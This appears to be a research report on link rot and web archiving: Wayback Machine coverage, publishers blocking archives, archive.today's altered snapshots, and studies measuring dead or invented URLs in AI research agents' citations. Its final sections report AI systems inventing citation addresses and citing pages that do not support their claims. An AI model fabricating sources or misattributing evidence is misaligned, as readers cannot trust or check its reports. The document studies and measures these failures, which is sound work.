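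InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links on Wikipedia and other wikis. It tests the links in an article's references and treats one as dead only after several failed checks on different days. It then looks for an archived snapshot from close to the date when the editor consulted the page. If the reference doesn't give that date, the bot can use the date when someone added the link, taken from Wikipedia's edit history. It adds the snapshot's address and date to the reference and marks the original link as dead. If it finds no snapshot, it labels the link as dead so that a person can look for a replacement.

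A snapshot from close to the right date may still have different text. Earlier research on scientific articles found that about three quarters of links to the wider web had no snapshot from within two weeks of publication. Wikipedia has an advantage because the Internet Archive follows a live feed of its edits and tries to save new links soon after they appear. The bot's later repairs therefore depend partly on copies the archive made around the time of the citation.

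Because the bot looks for dead links, it will generally miss a page that still loads but has changed. A casino site on a charity's old domain, for example, may return a normal success code. An editor would have to notice the problem and replace the link by hand.

If a page has only moved, its current address may be more useful than an archived copy, and projects such as FABLE try to find that address. But the page may have been edited since it was cited, so a reader who wants to verify a particular sentence may still need the archived copy.

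Other programs can search for snapshots using Memento, a protocol that lets a client ask for a web page as it was at a particular time. The client sends the original address and the desired date to a service called a TimeGate, which redirects it to a snapshot, usually the closest in time. The archive's response includes the capture date, so the reader can see how far it is from the date requested. The client can also ask for a TimeMap, which lists all the snapshots of that address.

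Suppose a reader used Memento to request ssnat.com as it was on June 24, 2011, the date Justice Alito gave for his visit. If the closest snapshot were the one from April 14, the reader would get that page with its date and know it was ten weeks too early.

Many archives support the protocol, and a service that combines them can search them all with one request. Public Perma records are also available this way. A reader who had the original address of Pierce's article could therefore find the saved copy without knowing its code, 48VC-ZS62.

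A robust link is a hyperlink that contains the original address, the address of a snapshot and the date of the citation or snapshot, all in a form that programs can read. A reader can open the live page or the snapshot. If both have disappeared, the original address and date are enough to search other archives through Memento.

Some ordinary archive links already contain much of this information. The Wayback Machine address in The Chicago Manual of Style's example includes the page's original address and the digits 20240724170713, which mean 17:07:13 on July 24, 2024. Because such addresses are long, the manual also accepts the original address followed by the archive's name and the date of capture.

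A Perma Link doesn't contain the original page's address or the capture date. A Bluebook citation supplies the address, but for a dated page it gives the publication date rather than the capture date. If Perma.cc disappeared, a reader searching other archives would have to guess which version the author had seen. Adding the capture date to the citation would avoid this with almost no effort.

### Protection and cost

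The table compares the three approaches. "Relocation" means that the page still exists but at a different address.

| Approach | Loss | Change | Relocation | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made at citation | Protects, if the archive survives | Protects from the time of capture | Keeps the old version but does not find the new address | Authors, editors, court staff and libraries |
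| Persistent identifier | Protects only if another archive holds the work | Does not protect | Protects, if the publisher updates the address | Publishers and registration agencies |
| Repair afterwards | Protects if someone saved the page in time | Usually misses it | Often links to an old copy instead of the new address | Web archives and volunteers |

Only a copy made at the time of citation reliably protects against change. It is also the only approach that requires work for every citation, which the author does mainly for later readers. This may be why the Bluebook's editors moved from encouraging archiving to requiring it. With a DOI, the publisher does the work once for everyone who cites the article. Repairing links later requires no work from citing authors, but they can't control whether a good snapshot exists.

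The approaches work best together. For a journal article, the DOI helps readers find the current version, and a copy in a preservation archive protects against loss if the publisher closes. For a web page, an archive link lets readers see the saved text, and the original address and capture date let them search elsewhere if the archive fails.

All three depend on institutions that can pay for them over many years. Perma.cc's free service, for example, relies partly on paying customers. Dulin and Ziegler describe a federal grant to expand Perma.cc to more academic libraries and develop a commercial model that would support free use.

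At a 2026 conference, several speakers explained that web archives spend more on keeping skilled staff who can adapt the software as the web changes than they do on storage. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Sustaining the Infrastructure of Web Archiving* (2026) reports that most institutions at the conference used the same open-source tools, but few paid a proportionate share of the upkeep, and grants were shrinking. Perma.cc displays its saved pages with software from Webrecorder, a separate project. The speakers suggested that public bodies could require contributions to such projects when they buy web archiving services.

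## Where archives fail to hold the page

An archive can replace a dead page only if it saved a copy in time. In an April 2026 analysis for the Internet Archive, Sawood Alam, research lead for the Wayback Machine, checked how often the Wayback Machine had done so. He looked up the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's link-rot study, which include links from news, government and Wikipedia pages as well as the general sample of about a million web pages.

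### How much the Wayback Machine holds

Of the 5.4 million addresses, 26% were dead, 16% with a snapshot in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one. Another 18% still worked but had no snapshot, so the archive would have no copy if their owners took them down.

| Sample | Dead | Dead but archived | Share of dead addresses with a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Pew's addresses | 26% | 16% | 62% |
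| Pew's general sample | 27% | 13% | 48% |
| General sample, pages from 2013 | 38% | about 15% | 38% |
| New York Times links from 2013 | 40% | 38% | about 95% |
| Old Dominion sample | 65% | 65% | 100% |

The archive had 38% of the dead pages from 2013, which is about 15% of all the pages from that year, including those that still work. The opening summary of Alam's post mistakenly gives 15% as the share of dead pages rescued, and the Internet Archive's help page about publishers repeats this.

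The 48% for the general sample is probably too high for ordinary pages. Pew drew that sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has started adding Common Crawl's recent data to its collection, so nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample have snapshots. Alam and Graham call this "data contamination" in *Lost, but Preserved*, an earlier version of the analysis. The 2013 figure is less likely to be affected.

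The count of dead addresses may also be too high. Alam counted any page that returned an error code as dead, whereas Pew counted refusals such as a 403 as working pages. Pew found that only 5% to 11% of the links on news, government and Wikipedia pages were dead, but Alam's totals imply about 26% for the addresses outside the general sample. Part of the gap may be because he counted each address once, however many pages linked to it. Refusals probably contribute too. If they explain much of the gap, fewer than 10% of the addresses are really gone from both the web and the archive.

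Links from newspaper pages did far better. Of the 88,000 Times links, only about 2% were both dead and missing from the archive. Alam warns against relying on this result, because he collected the links from Times pages that the archive had already saved. An archive that holds an article is more likely to hold the pages the article links to. Some of the advantage may be real, at least for newer links, because the archive now takes lists of addresses from services that monitor the news, such as GDELT and Media Cloud. The Old Dominion result can't be used to estimate coverage, because that team drew its whole sample from the Wayback Machine's index.

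All these figures include snapshots regardless of what they show or when the archive made them. Most web links in scientific articles have no snapshot from around the time of publication, so the share of dead citations with a copy of what the author read must be lower than the figures in the table.

Alam lists several reasons why the archive misses pages. It has limited resources, it often learns of a page too late, and its crawlers have trouble with pages that rely heavily on scripts. Logins and paywalls keep it out of others. Some sites also block its crawlers on purpose, and many more news sites have begun to do so since 2025.

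### Publishers that keep the archive out

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in robots.txt, a public text file that crawlers can read before collecting pages, but they don't have to comply. As late as 2015, the Internet Archive told site owners to use this file to keep their sites out of its Wayback Machine, and the Washington Post was among the news sites that did, according to The Intercept (2023). In 2017 the Internet Archive announced that it would stop following robots.txt.

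The recent wave of blocking began with Reddit, which announced in 2025 that it would keep the Internet Archive out of its forums. Reddit was selling AI companies access to its users' posts, and said it had found other AI companies taking the posts from the Wayback Machine instead.

News publishers followed. In January 2026 Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive. Deck and Tameez (2026) reported in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that the total was 382 by May. Of those 382 sites, 342 were local news sites and 93% were in the United States.

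The two totals are not directly comparable. For the May count, Deck and Tameez added sites from outside the original list and checked for blocks on another crawler, Heritrix, after confirming that it belonged to the archive. Some of the 141 additional sites may already have been blocking the archive in January. The totals also include sites that block a crawler name that the Wayback Machine does not use, according to its director, Mark Graham, so blocking that name alone has no effect.

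USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owned most of the 241 sites counted in January. Nieman Lab put its share at about 80% in one article and about 87% in another. The company owned only about 210 sites on the full list, or 18%, so nearly all of its sites must have blocked the archive. By May, sites belonging to four other large newspaper owners, including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing, were also blocking it.

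Readers can also learn little from robots.txt about which archived pages they can still find. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes Nieman Lab's January findings on several publishers. The Guardian had its articles removed from the Wayback Machine's URL search and APIs, but left its home and topic pages. The New York Times blocked the archive's crawlers by technical means as well as in robots.txt. A search for a URL from the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. newspaper, returned only a notice that the Wayback Machine had excluded it. Such an exclusion can hide snapshots taken years before the dispute.

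The archive seems to be respecting the new blocks, despite its 2017 announcement. heise online's *Fighting AI training* gives El País and Le Monde as examples.

Most of the publishers fear that AI companies will use the archive to get articles they haven't paid for or can't take from the publishers' own sites. The Guardian's head of licensing, Robert Hahn, worried mainly about the archive's API, which lets programs request data in bulk. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well organised, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Baltimore Banner worried instead that chatbots would cite its reporting improperly, Hackaday (2026) reports.

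Graham replies that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that the archive limits the rate of requests and watches for new patterns of scraping. It restricts bulk downloads, and its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and the Guardian described its block as a precaution.

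The Internet Archive goes too far when it calls the publishers' concerns "unfounded" on its help page. A publisher's logs record visits to its own site, so they probably wouldn't show someone downloading its articles from an archive. Reddit's allegation also suggests that the risk is real. The archive is better placed to know because it can see who requests its snapshots, but outsiders can't easily check how well its limits work.

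The harm to readers is easier to see. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering part of New York State with little other local news, told fellow journalists that he relies heavily on archived articles from newspapers that have closed. Publishers could keep their own archives, but Fortune (2026) points out that a third party's copies can also show when a publisher has revised a story. The Internet Archive is helping to train newsrooms in preservation. The first group had 33 outlets, and the aim is to reach 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

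The May count appears to be the latest. The underlying dispute over AI and news has continued in court. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in October that USA Today Co. had sued OpenAI. Pew's sample ends in 2023, so Alam's figures mostly reflect what the archive could save before the blocks. Coverage of news articles from 2026 may well be worse.

### Archives that close, move or go offline

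*Going, Going, Still There*, the 2005 article on links in health research, describes WebCite, a service Gunther Eysenbach created so that scholars could save the web pages they cited. WebCite was offline from October 2021 to June 2023. It no longer accepts new pages, and its old snapshots are available only intermittently. A citation to a WebCite copy could therefore have been a dead link for 20 months, even if the original page still worked.

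Larger archives also have outages. In October 2024 a data breach and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with requests, took the Internet Archive offline. Its Wayback Machine returned several days later in read-only form, so people could open old snapshots but could not yet save new pages.

An archive can also keep its snapshots but break every link to them. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 snapshots in 17 archives from November 2017 to January 2019. In that time, four of the archives moved their snapshots to new addresses without redirecting programs from the old ones, so the team had to work out the new addresses by hand. They compared each snapshot's capture time, original page address and status code with the earlier values, and counted the snapshot as missing if any differed.

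| Archive | Snapshots followed | Counted as missing | Not found in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and Archives Canada | 351 | 49 | 2 |
| National Library of Ireland | 979 | 192 | 0 |
| Public Record Office of Northern Ireland | 469 | 114 | 0 |
| Perma.cc | 182 | 182 | 18 |
| Total | 1,981 | 537 | 20 |

The total of 537 overstates the damage because the rule is very strict. One Irish snapshot of the BBC's news page counted as missing even though the new archive had an identical-looking copy from ten minutes later. Other differences were serious. A request for the Canadian archive's February 2006 copy of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention home page now led to a copy from that October, with different content.

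The team found some version of all but 20 (1%) of the snapshots. The broken addresses are a bigger problem for someone following a citation. In the Canadian case, all 351 old links led to the new archive's home page, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal's old document links had. The Perma.cc snapshots had been at perma-archives.org, not at the perma.cc addresses that law journals print, so ordinary Perma Links may have kept working.

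Two of the archives had further problems. The Irish snapshots were originally at europarchive.org, but by August 2018 an apparent spam site had taken over that domain. In April 2020, the Canadian archive's new site began displaying a notice that the collection was unavailable. The notice was still there when Aturban and his co-authors wrote their paper, so none of the 351 snapshots was accessible.

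### What a missing snapshot shows

Because archives have so many gaps, a missing snapshot is weak evidence that a page never existed, although researchers use it to identify addresses that AI systems have invented. Common Crawl had fetched every page in Pew's general sample, so all of them had existed. Yet about 14% were dead and had no snapshot in the Wayback Machine, and treating that as proof of invention would have misclassified them all.

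A missing snapshot is stronger evidence that an address never existed if the archive usually saves pages of that kind. Suppose a list has 200 dead addresses, of which 100 once led to real pages and 100 never existed, and the archive has no snapshots of the second group. If the real pages resemble Pew's general sample, 14 out of every 27 dead ones have no snapshot, or about 52 of the 100. About 152 addresses on the list would then have no snapshot, and the chance that any one of them never existed would be 100/152, or about 66%.

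If the real pages resemble the Times links instead, only about 5 of the 100 have no snapshot, and the chance rises to 100/105, or 95%. The test therefore works much better for pages that newspapers linked to than for obscure ones. The publishers' blocks will make the test less reliable for news articles, because more real articles will have no snapshot.

A program that looks up snapshots also has to distinguish between an archive that has no snapshot and a lookup that failed for another reason. The archive may be offline, or it may reject the request because the program has sent too many. If a publisher has had its site excluded, the result is not evidence of whether an article existed. Searching several archives helps, since a smaller one may hold a page that the Wayback Machine missed.

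### Wrong pages and altered copies

A snapshot may contain an error message instead of the cited page if the site was down or refused the crawler. Some archives return the original error code with such a snapshot, but others return a 200, like a soft 404 on the live web. The Irish collection's former host, for example, returned a 200 for a saved notice that Amazon's site was temporarily unavailable.

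The same host also returned a 200 status code for a saved 403 error page from the White House website. After the collection moved, a request for that snapshot led to a White House speech captured two days earlier at a different address. Judging by the status codes, a program would have received a genuine page from the right site in both collections, but neither snapshot showed the requested home page.

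To display a snapshot, an archive reassembles the page from separately saved text, images and scripts, and often adds its own banner. The result can differ from one viewing to the next even if nobody has changed the saved files, which makes tampering harder to detect. One way to check for tampering is to compare a snapshot's current cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, with an earlier one. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* and concluded that it doesn't work for public web archives.

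Tampering became a practical concern in 2026 because of archive.today, an anonymously run service that saves pages on request. It is unrelated to the Internet Archive. English Wikipedia had linked to it almost 700,000 times. In January the service added a script to its CAPTCHA page to overwhelm a small blog with repeated requests from visitors' browsers. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had investigated who ran the service.

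Wikipedia's editors began a formal discussion on February 7 about whether to keep links to archive.today. The main argument for keeping them was that the site held the only surviving copy of many sources. On February 18 evidence emerged that the site's operator had altered some snapshots, putting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator used. Tom's Hardware reports that the altered snapshots were of a third party's blog post that Patokallio had mentioned in his account of the attack.

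According to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, English Wikipedia's discussion closed on February 20 with a decision to stop using archive.today, remove existing links and eventually block new ones. French Wikipedia also blocked the site. An administrator declined to block it on every Wikimedia project because too many of them used it and English Wikipedia could not decide for the rest.

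A reader can't tell from an archive.today snapshot whether the operator has changed it, and the operator had already changed some. All the known alterations concern one feud, and most of the other snapshots are probably faithful, as one editor objected after the decision. The editors who closed the discussion also noted that other links could replace most of those to archive.today.

The remaining links are harder to replace, partly because the Internet Archive lets publishers exclude their sites from the Wayback Machine. Archive.today is less trustworthy, but it ignores robots.txt and often gets past paywalls. As more publishers block the Wayback Machine, archive.today may hold the only public copy of more news articles.

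To guard against altered snapshots, *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing the hashes of archived pages and saving those records in several independent archives, because someone who can alter an archive's pages can probably alter any hashes stored there too. The idea is sound, but the 2023 test suggests that a mismatch between hashes will often be a false alarm.

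Comparing the readable text of two snapshots avoids many of those false alarms, provided that different organisations captured the page at about the same time. If the relevant passage is the same in both, it is unlikely that either organisation tampered with it. This check is impossible when only one archive holds the page, so the reliability of the copy depends entirely on that archive.

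## Dead and invented links in research agents' reports

A link in a research agent's report can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model made up an address that never existed. If the page has disappeared, the agent's search index may still have listed it, the model may have reproduced its address from training data, or the page may have gone after the agent finished writing. Web addresses follow patterns, such as a newspaper's domain followed by a date and the words of a headline, so a language model can write a plausible one for an article it has never opened.

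Readers may still find a dead page in an archive, but an invented address never led to any evidence. Both usually return a 404, so researchers look up each non-resolving URL (one that returns an error or no connection) in the Wayback Machine. They call the URL stale if they find a snapshot; otherwise, they infer that the model invented it and usually call it "hallucinated".

### Links written with and without search

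An early study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and address. They already knew the correct addresses, so they did not need an archive to check the answers. Of the links in Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers also had links that failed.

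The team had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so nearly all the articles were presumably still online, and link rot can explain few of these failures. Grok often named the right article but gave a URL that did not exist. Most of the other tools did this far less often. The team ran each query only once, in February 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these tools.

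In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) asked systems with and without search to each review 117 research ideas against the literature and link to every paper they cited. A program counted the links that returned a 404, a 410 or a code in the 500s. For four models without search, 14% to 23% of links failed, and the newest of the four, GPT-5.1 Instant, had the highest rate. The rate was 1.7% for a version of GPT-4o that could search the web and 1.1% for OpenAI Deep Research. The team's own system had no failed links. It takes its papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of research literature, and checks the citations again at the end.

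These counts leave out many bad links, because some publishers return a 403 or even a 200 for addresses that lead to no paper. When the researchers opened links by hand, they found that up to half the links in some Claude 4 Sonnet reviews were invalid, as were 22% in one review by the GPT-4o search model. Search clearly makes models invent fewer links, but how many fewer is uncertain.

### Failure rates in ten systems

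Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links on a much larger scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, using two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected reports on these questions from 23 systems, containing 53,090 URLs. Rao and colleagues analysed the 23,269 URLs in reports from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems. They left out the other 13 systems for lack of usable data. Every link from three of these had been classed as invented, which suggested that those systems had not really searched the web.

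The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Three newer models with search produced 168,021 URLs for these questions.

A program requested each URL with headers that imitated a browser's. It counted a URL as non-resolving if the connection failed, the request timed out, or the server returned an HTTP code in the 400s or 500s other than 403. It then searched the Wayback Machine for a snapshot from any date. The table gives the DRBench results.

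| System | URLs | Non-resolving | Stale | Labelled invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
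| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, and Rao and colleagues labelled 3% to 13% of all links as invented. A typical Gemini Deep Research report had 113 links, of which about 21 failed, including 15 with no snapshot. A typical OpenAI Deep Research report had 41 links, of which about four failed.

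Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search and read over many steps, invent links more often than models that only add a search to a single answer, but their data don't show that working in many steps leads to more invention. When the links are pooled, 10.7% of the two agents' links were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight other systems. Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' pooled rate mostly reflects Gemini's. The two agents were at opposite ends of the range, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search models.

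The researchers suggest that Gemini may have blended parts of several addresses it had read, and that OpenAI's agent may restrict its links to pages it actually visited. They could not check either idea because they had no access to the systems' internals.

### Differences between fields

On ExpertQA, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's URLs did not resolve, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the three models combined, the rate ranged by field from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. The theology figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% to 14.6%.

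| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.1% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 14.7% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Economics | 6.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Business | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues describe medicine as a problem for all three models and suggest that medical pages often move or disappear when clinical guidelines change. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1's rate for medicine was below its own average, and most of the high overall rate comes from Claude. If unstable medical pages were the main cause, all three models should have had similar trouble. Which sites each model's search tool selects probably matters more than the field.

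These rates are also a poor measure of how often models invent addresses. For DRBench, the team extracted addresses from the text of the reports. For ExpertQA, they took them from the search records in each provider's response, such as Anthropic's search results and OpenAI's list of search sources. A model can't have invented an address that its search tool returned, so the ExpertQA rates mostly reflect how current the search indexes were and how websites treated the checking program.

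### How many of the links were really invented

The label "invented" can be wrong because the archive doesn't save every page. In the Internet Archive's analysis of Pew's samples, 38% of all dead addresses had no snapshot, as did 52% of those in the general sample.

The number of stale links makes it possible to estimate how many real pages carry the wrong label. Let S be the share of a system's links that are stale, H the share labelled invented, and u the fraction of real dead pages that have no snapshot. The stale links are then the fraction 1 − u of the real dead pages, and the real pages without a snapshot amount to S × u/(1 − u). Subtracting these from H leaves an estimate of the links that the model really invented:

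invented = H − S × u/(1 − u)

For OpenAI Deep Research, 6.6% of links are dead but have an archived snapshot, and 3.5% are labelled invented because they are dead and have no snapshot. If the archive never saved 38% of the real pages that are now dead, those unsaved pages should make up about 4.0% of the links (6.6 × 0.38/0.62). If it never saved 52%, they should make up about 7%. Both figures are higher than 3.5%, so every link labelled invented could have been a real page that the archive never saved.

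In Gemini Deep Research's reports, 5.2% of links are dead but have an archived copy (S), and 13.3% are dead with no archived copy (H). By the same calculation, real pages that were never archived account for 3.2 percentage points of H if 38% of real dead pages are unarchived (u), and 5.6 points if 52% are. The rest of H, between 7.7% and 10.1% of all links, was probably invented.

The next table applies the formula to all ten systems. It includes a value of 5% for u, roughly what the Internet Archive found for links from New York Times pages. The table shows negative results as 0%.

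| System | Labelled invented | Estimate if u is 5% | Estimate if u is 38% | Estimate if u is 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
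| Four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 7.7% |

The estimated share of links that OpenAI's agent and the two Claude models invented is therefore either about 3% or zero, depending on the choice of u. There are reasons to expect u to be low for cited pages. Search engines favour established sites, which archives visit often, and the Internet Archive deliberately saves pages that Wikipedia and news articles link to. Agents also seem to prefer well-known sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the pages AI systems cite come from more popular sites than the pages in their search results as a whole.

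However, the same study contains more direct evidence, which points to a high value. Amani and colleagues analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. The records included the search results, so the team could check whether each cited address had appeared in them. They then applied a rule similar to Rao and colleagues', classifying an address that returned a 404 or 410 as dead if it had a snapshot and as hallucinated if it had none.

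ChatGPT cited 159,580 addresses that had appeared in its search results. Of these, 2,566 were dead but had a snapshot, and another 3,190 were dead and had none. The rule labels the 3,190 as hallucinated, although the search tool had supplied them all. Nearly all were presumably real pages that had disappeared without a copy. That would put u at 3,190/5,756, or 55%, slightly above the figure for Pew's general sample. At that value, the estimate for OpenAI Deep Research stays at zero, and about 7% of Gemini Deep Research's links were still probably invented.

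This value may not apply exactly to research reports, because people often use ChatGPT's search for travel and shopping, and archives may save hotel and product pages less often than the sources of a research report. A search index can also contain addresses that never worked. Still, the result shows that a page cited by an AI system may be poorly archived.

Another 8,930 of ChatGPT's cited addresses had not appeared in its search results, so the model may have written them from memory. Of these, 155 were dead, and 87 of the dead ones (56%) had no snapshot. If ChatGPT had been inventing many addresses, this share should have been well above the 55% for dead addresses from search. Even if all 87 were invented, they would make up only 1% of the addresses that had not appeared in search results and about one in 2,000 of all ChatGPT's citations. Some of the 845 addresses in this group that the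 program could not classify may also be invented.

Invented links may have become rarer because newer systems copy more of their links from search results. In the ChatGPT conversations, 92.7% of the addresses that GPT-4o cited had appeared in the results, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini was an exception at 91.6%. When Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models, all 6,790 addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited came from its search results. But most of the answers were short chat replies with a handful of citations, not long research reports.

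### Other reasons for a missing snapshot

About 109 links from the four older OpenAI search models in the Rao study failed, and none had an archived snapshot. Rao and colleagues conclude that these models invented every failed link. Gaps in the archive can't explain the result. If all 109 had once been real pages, the archive should have held about 49 of them even if it missed 55% of real dead pages.

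A systematic fault in the addresses could also produce this pattern. The program extracted addresses by searching the reports for text beginning with "http", so it could have included punctuation that followed a link. If a search tool had added a tracking tag to each address, the archive might hold the page only under the plain address. A temporary redirect address from a search tool would also stop working without leaving a snapshot. Opening some of the 109 links by hand would probably show which explanation is right, and the same check would help with the remaining Gemini links.

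The 10.1% of OpenAI Deep Research's links that failed could include many that worked when the agent wrote the report. The DRBench reports date from 2025, and Rao and colleagues checked the links later, for a paper that appeared in April 2026. In Pew's data, 8% of pages were gone about six months after a crawler had fetched them.

Fewer links probably died during the delay than Pew's rate would suggest, since only 5.4% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Flash failed for any reason. The delay also doesn't undermine the estimates above, because the formula accounts for real pages whether they died before or after the agent cited them. But a study that checks links months later can't show how many were already dead when the agent cited them.

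Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds. Some errors do make the rates too low, such as leaving out 403 responses, which may conceal some invented links. But gaps in the archive make real pages look invented, as their footnote acknowledges, and this inflates the rates. For several of the ten systems, the overcount could be as large as the whole reported rate.

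### Refused requests

Studies also disagree about how to treat a 403, the code a server sends when it refuses a request. Rao and colleagues do not count it as a failure, but *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does, on the grounds that the page is not accessible. The table shows how four studies classify responses. The percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Counted as failures | Treatment of a 403 | Links that failed |
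|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Codes in the 400s and 500s, failed connections, timeouts | Not a failure | 5% to 18% on DRBench |
| Onweller and colleagues | Errors, timeouts, blocked access | A failure | 0% to 6% for leading models |
| Moussa and colleagues | 404, 410, codes in the 500s | Not a failure | 1.1% for OpenAI Deep Research |
| Amani and colleagues | 404, 410 | Unknown | 3.5% for ChatGPT |

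Whether 403 responses count as failures can change results a great deal. In the ExpertQA data, 17.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's URLs and 6.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's returned a 403. Counting these as failures would raise Claude's rate from 9.4% to 26.4% and Gemini's from 4.2% to 10.8%, widening the gap between them from 5.2 to 15.6 percentage points. Most of the 403s came from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. The prompt had asked for scholarly sources, so a model that followed it closely would have received more 403s.

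Reddit causes a similar problem by limiting how many requests a program can make. Reddit links made up 18% of GPT-5.1's URLs, and Rao and colleagues counted them all as working because the ones they opened individually loaded. Counting them as dead would raise GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

To check unclear responses, Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the ExpertQA addresses in an automated browser. Among those that had returned a 403, 16% showed the page, 84% showed a paywall or a notice blocking access, and 0.3% were dead. The researchers count the blocked pages as live, but a paywall or blocking notice shows only that the website is running. A site that blocks automated visits may show the same notice for an invented article address as for a real one. Academic links are also a likely target for invention, so excluding 403s could hide some of the cases the study was meant to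 find.

The main rule also produces errors in the other direction, because it counts every failed connection as non-resolving. In the browser test, 52% of the addresses where the first connection had failed turned out to be live or blocked.

Onweller and colleagues used the strictest rule on refusals and still found that more than 94% of leading models' links worked. For GPT-5.4, only one link check in 2,159 failed. Newer models may partly explain these results, but the method also helped. The team's software fetched each cited page in the same process that produced the report, which left little time for link rot. It could also load pages that rely on scripts, and it retried failed requests up to five times.

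### Working links that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions, had them write reports using web search, and used a program to match each sentence to its citation. They then checked three things: whether the link worked, whether the cited page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts. A language model judged the last two, and gave no credit if the facts were missing from the page or if it was uncertain.

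For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Newer models sometimes did worse on this last measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 24% to 51%, and most of their attempts produced no usable report.

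These percentages may understate the support. When several sentences have a single citation at the end, the program assigns it to all of them, although the writer may have meant it only for the last. A claim may also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, and the agent may have found it elsewhere. Amani and colleagues found that, for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but never cited, so a reader who followed the links would not find the evidence.

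In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make for each report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

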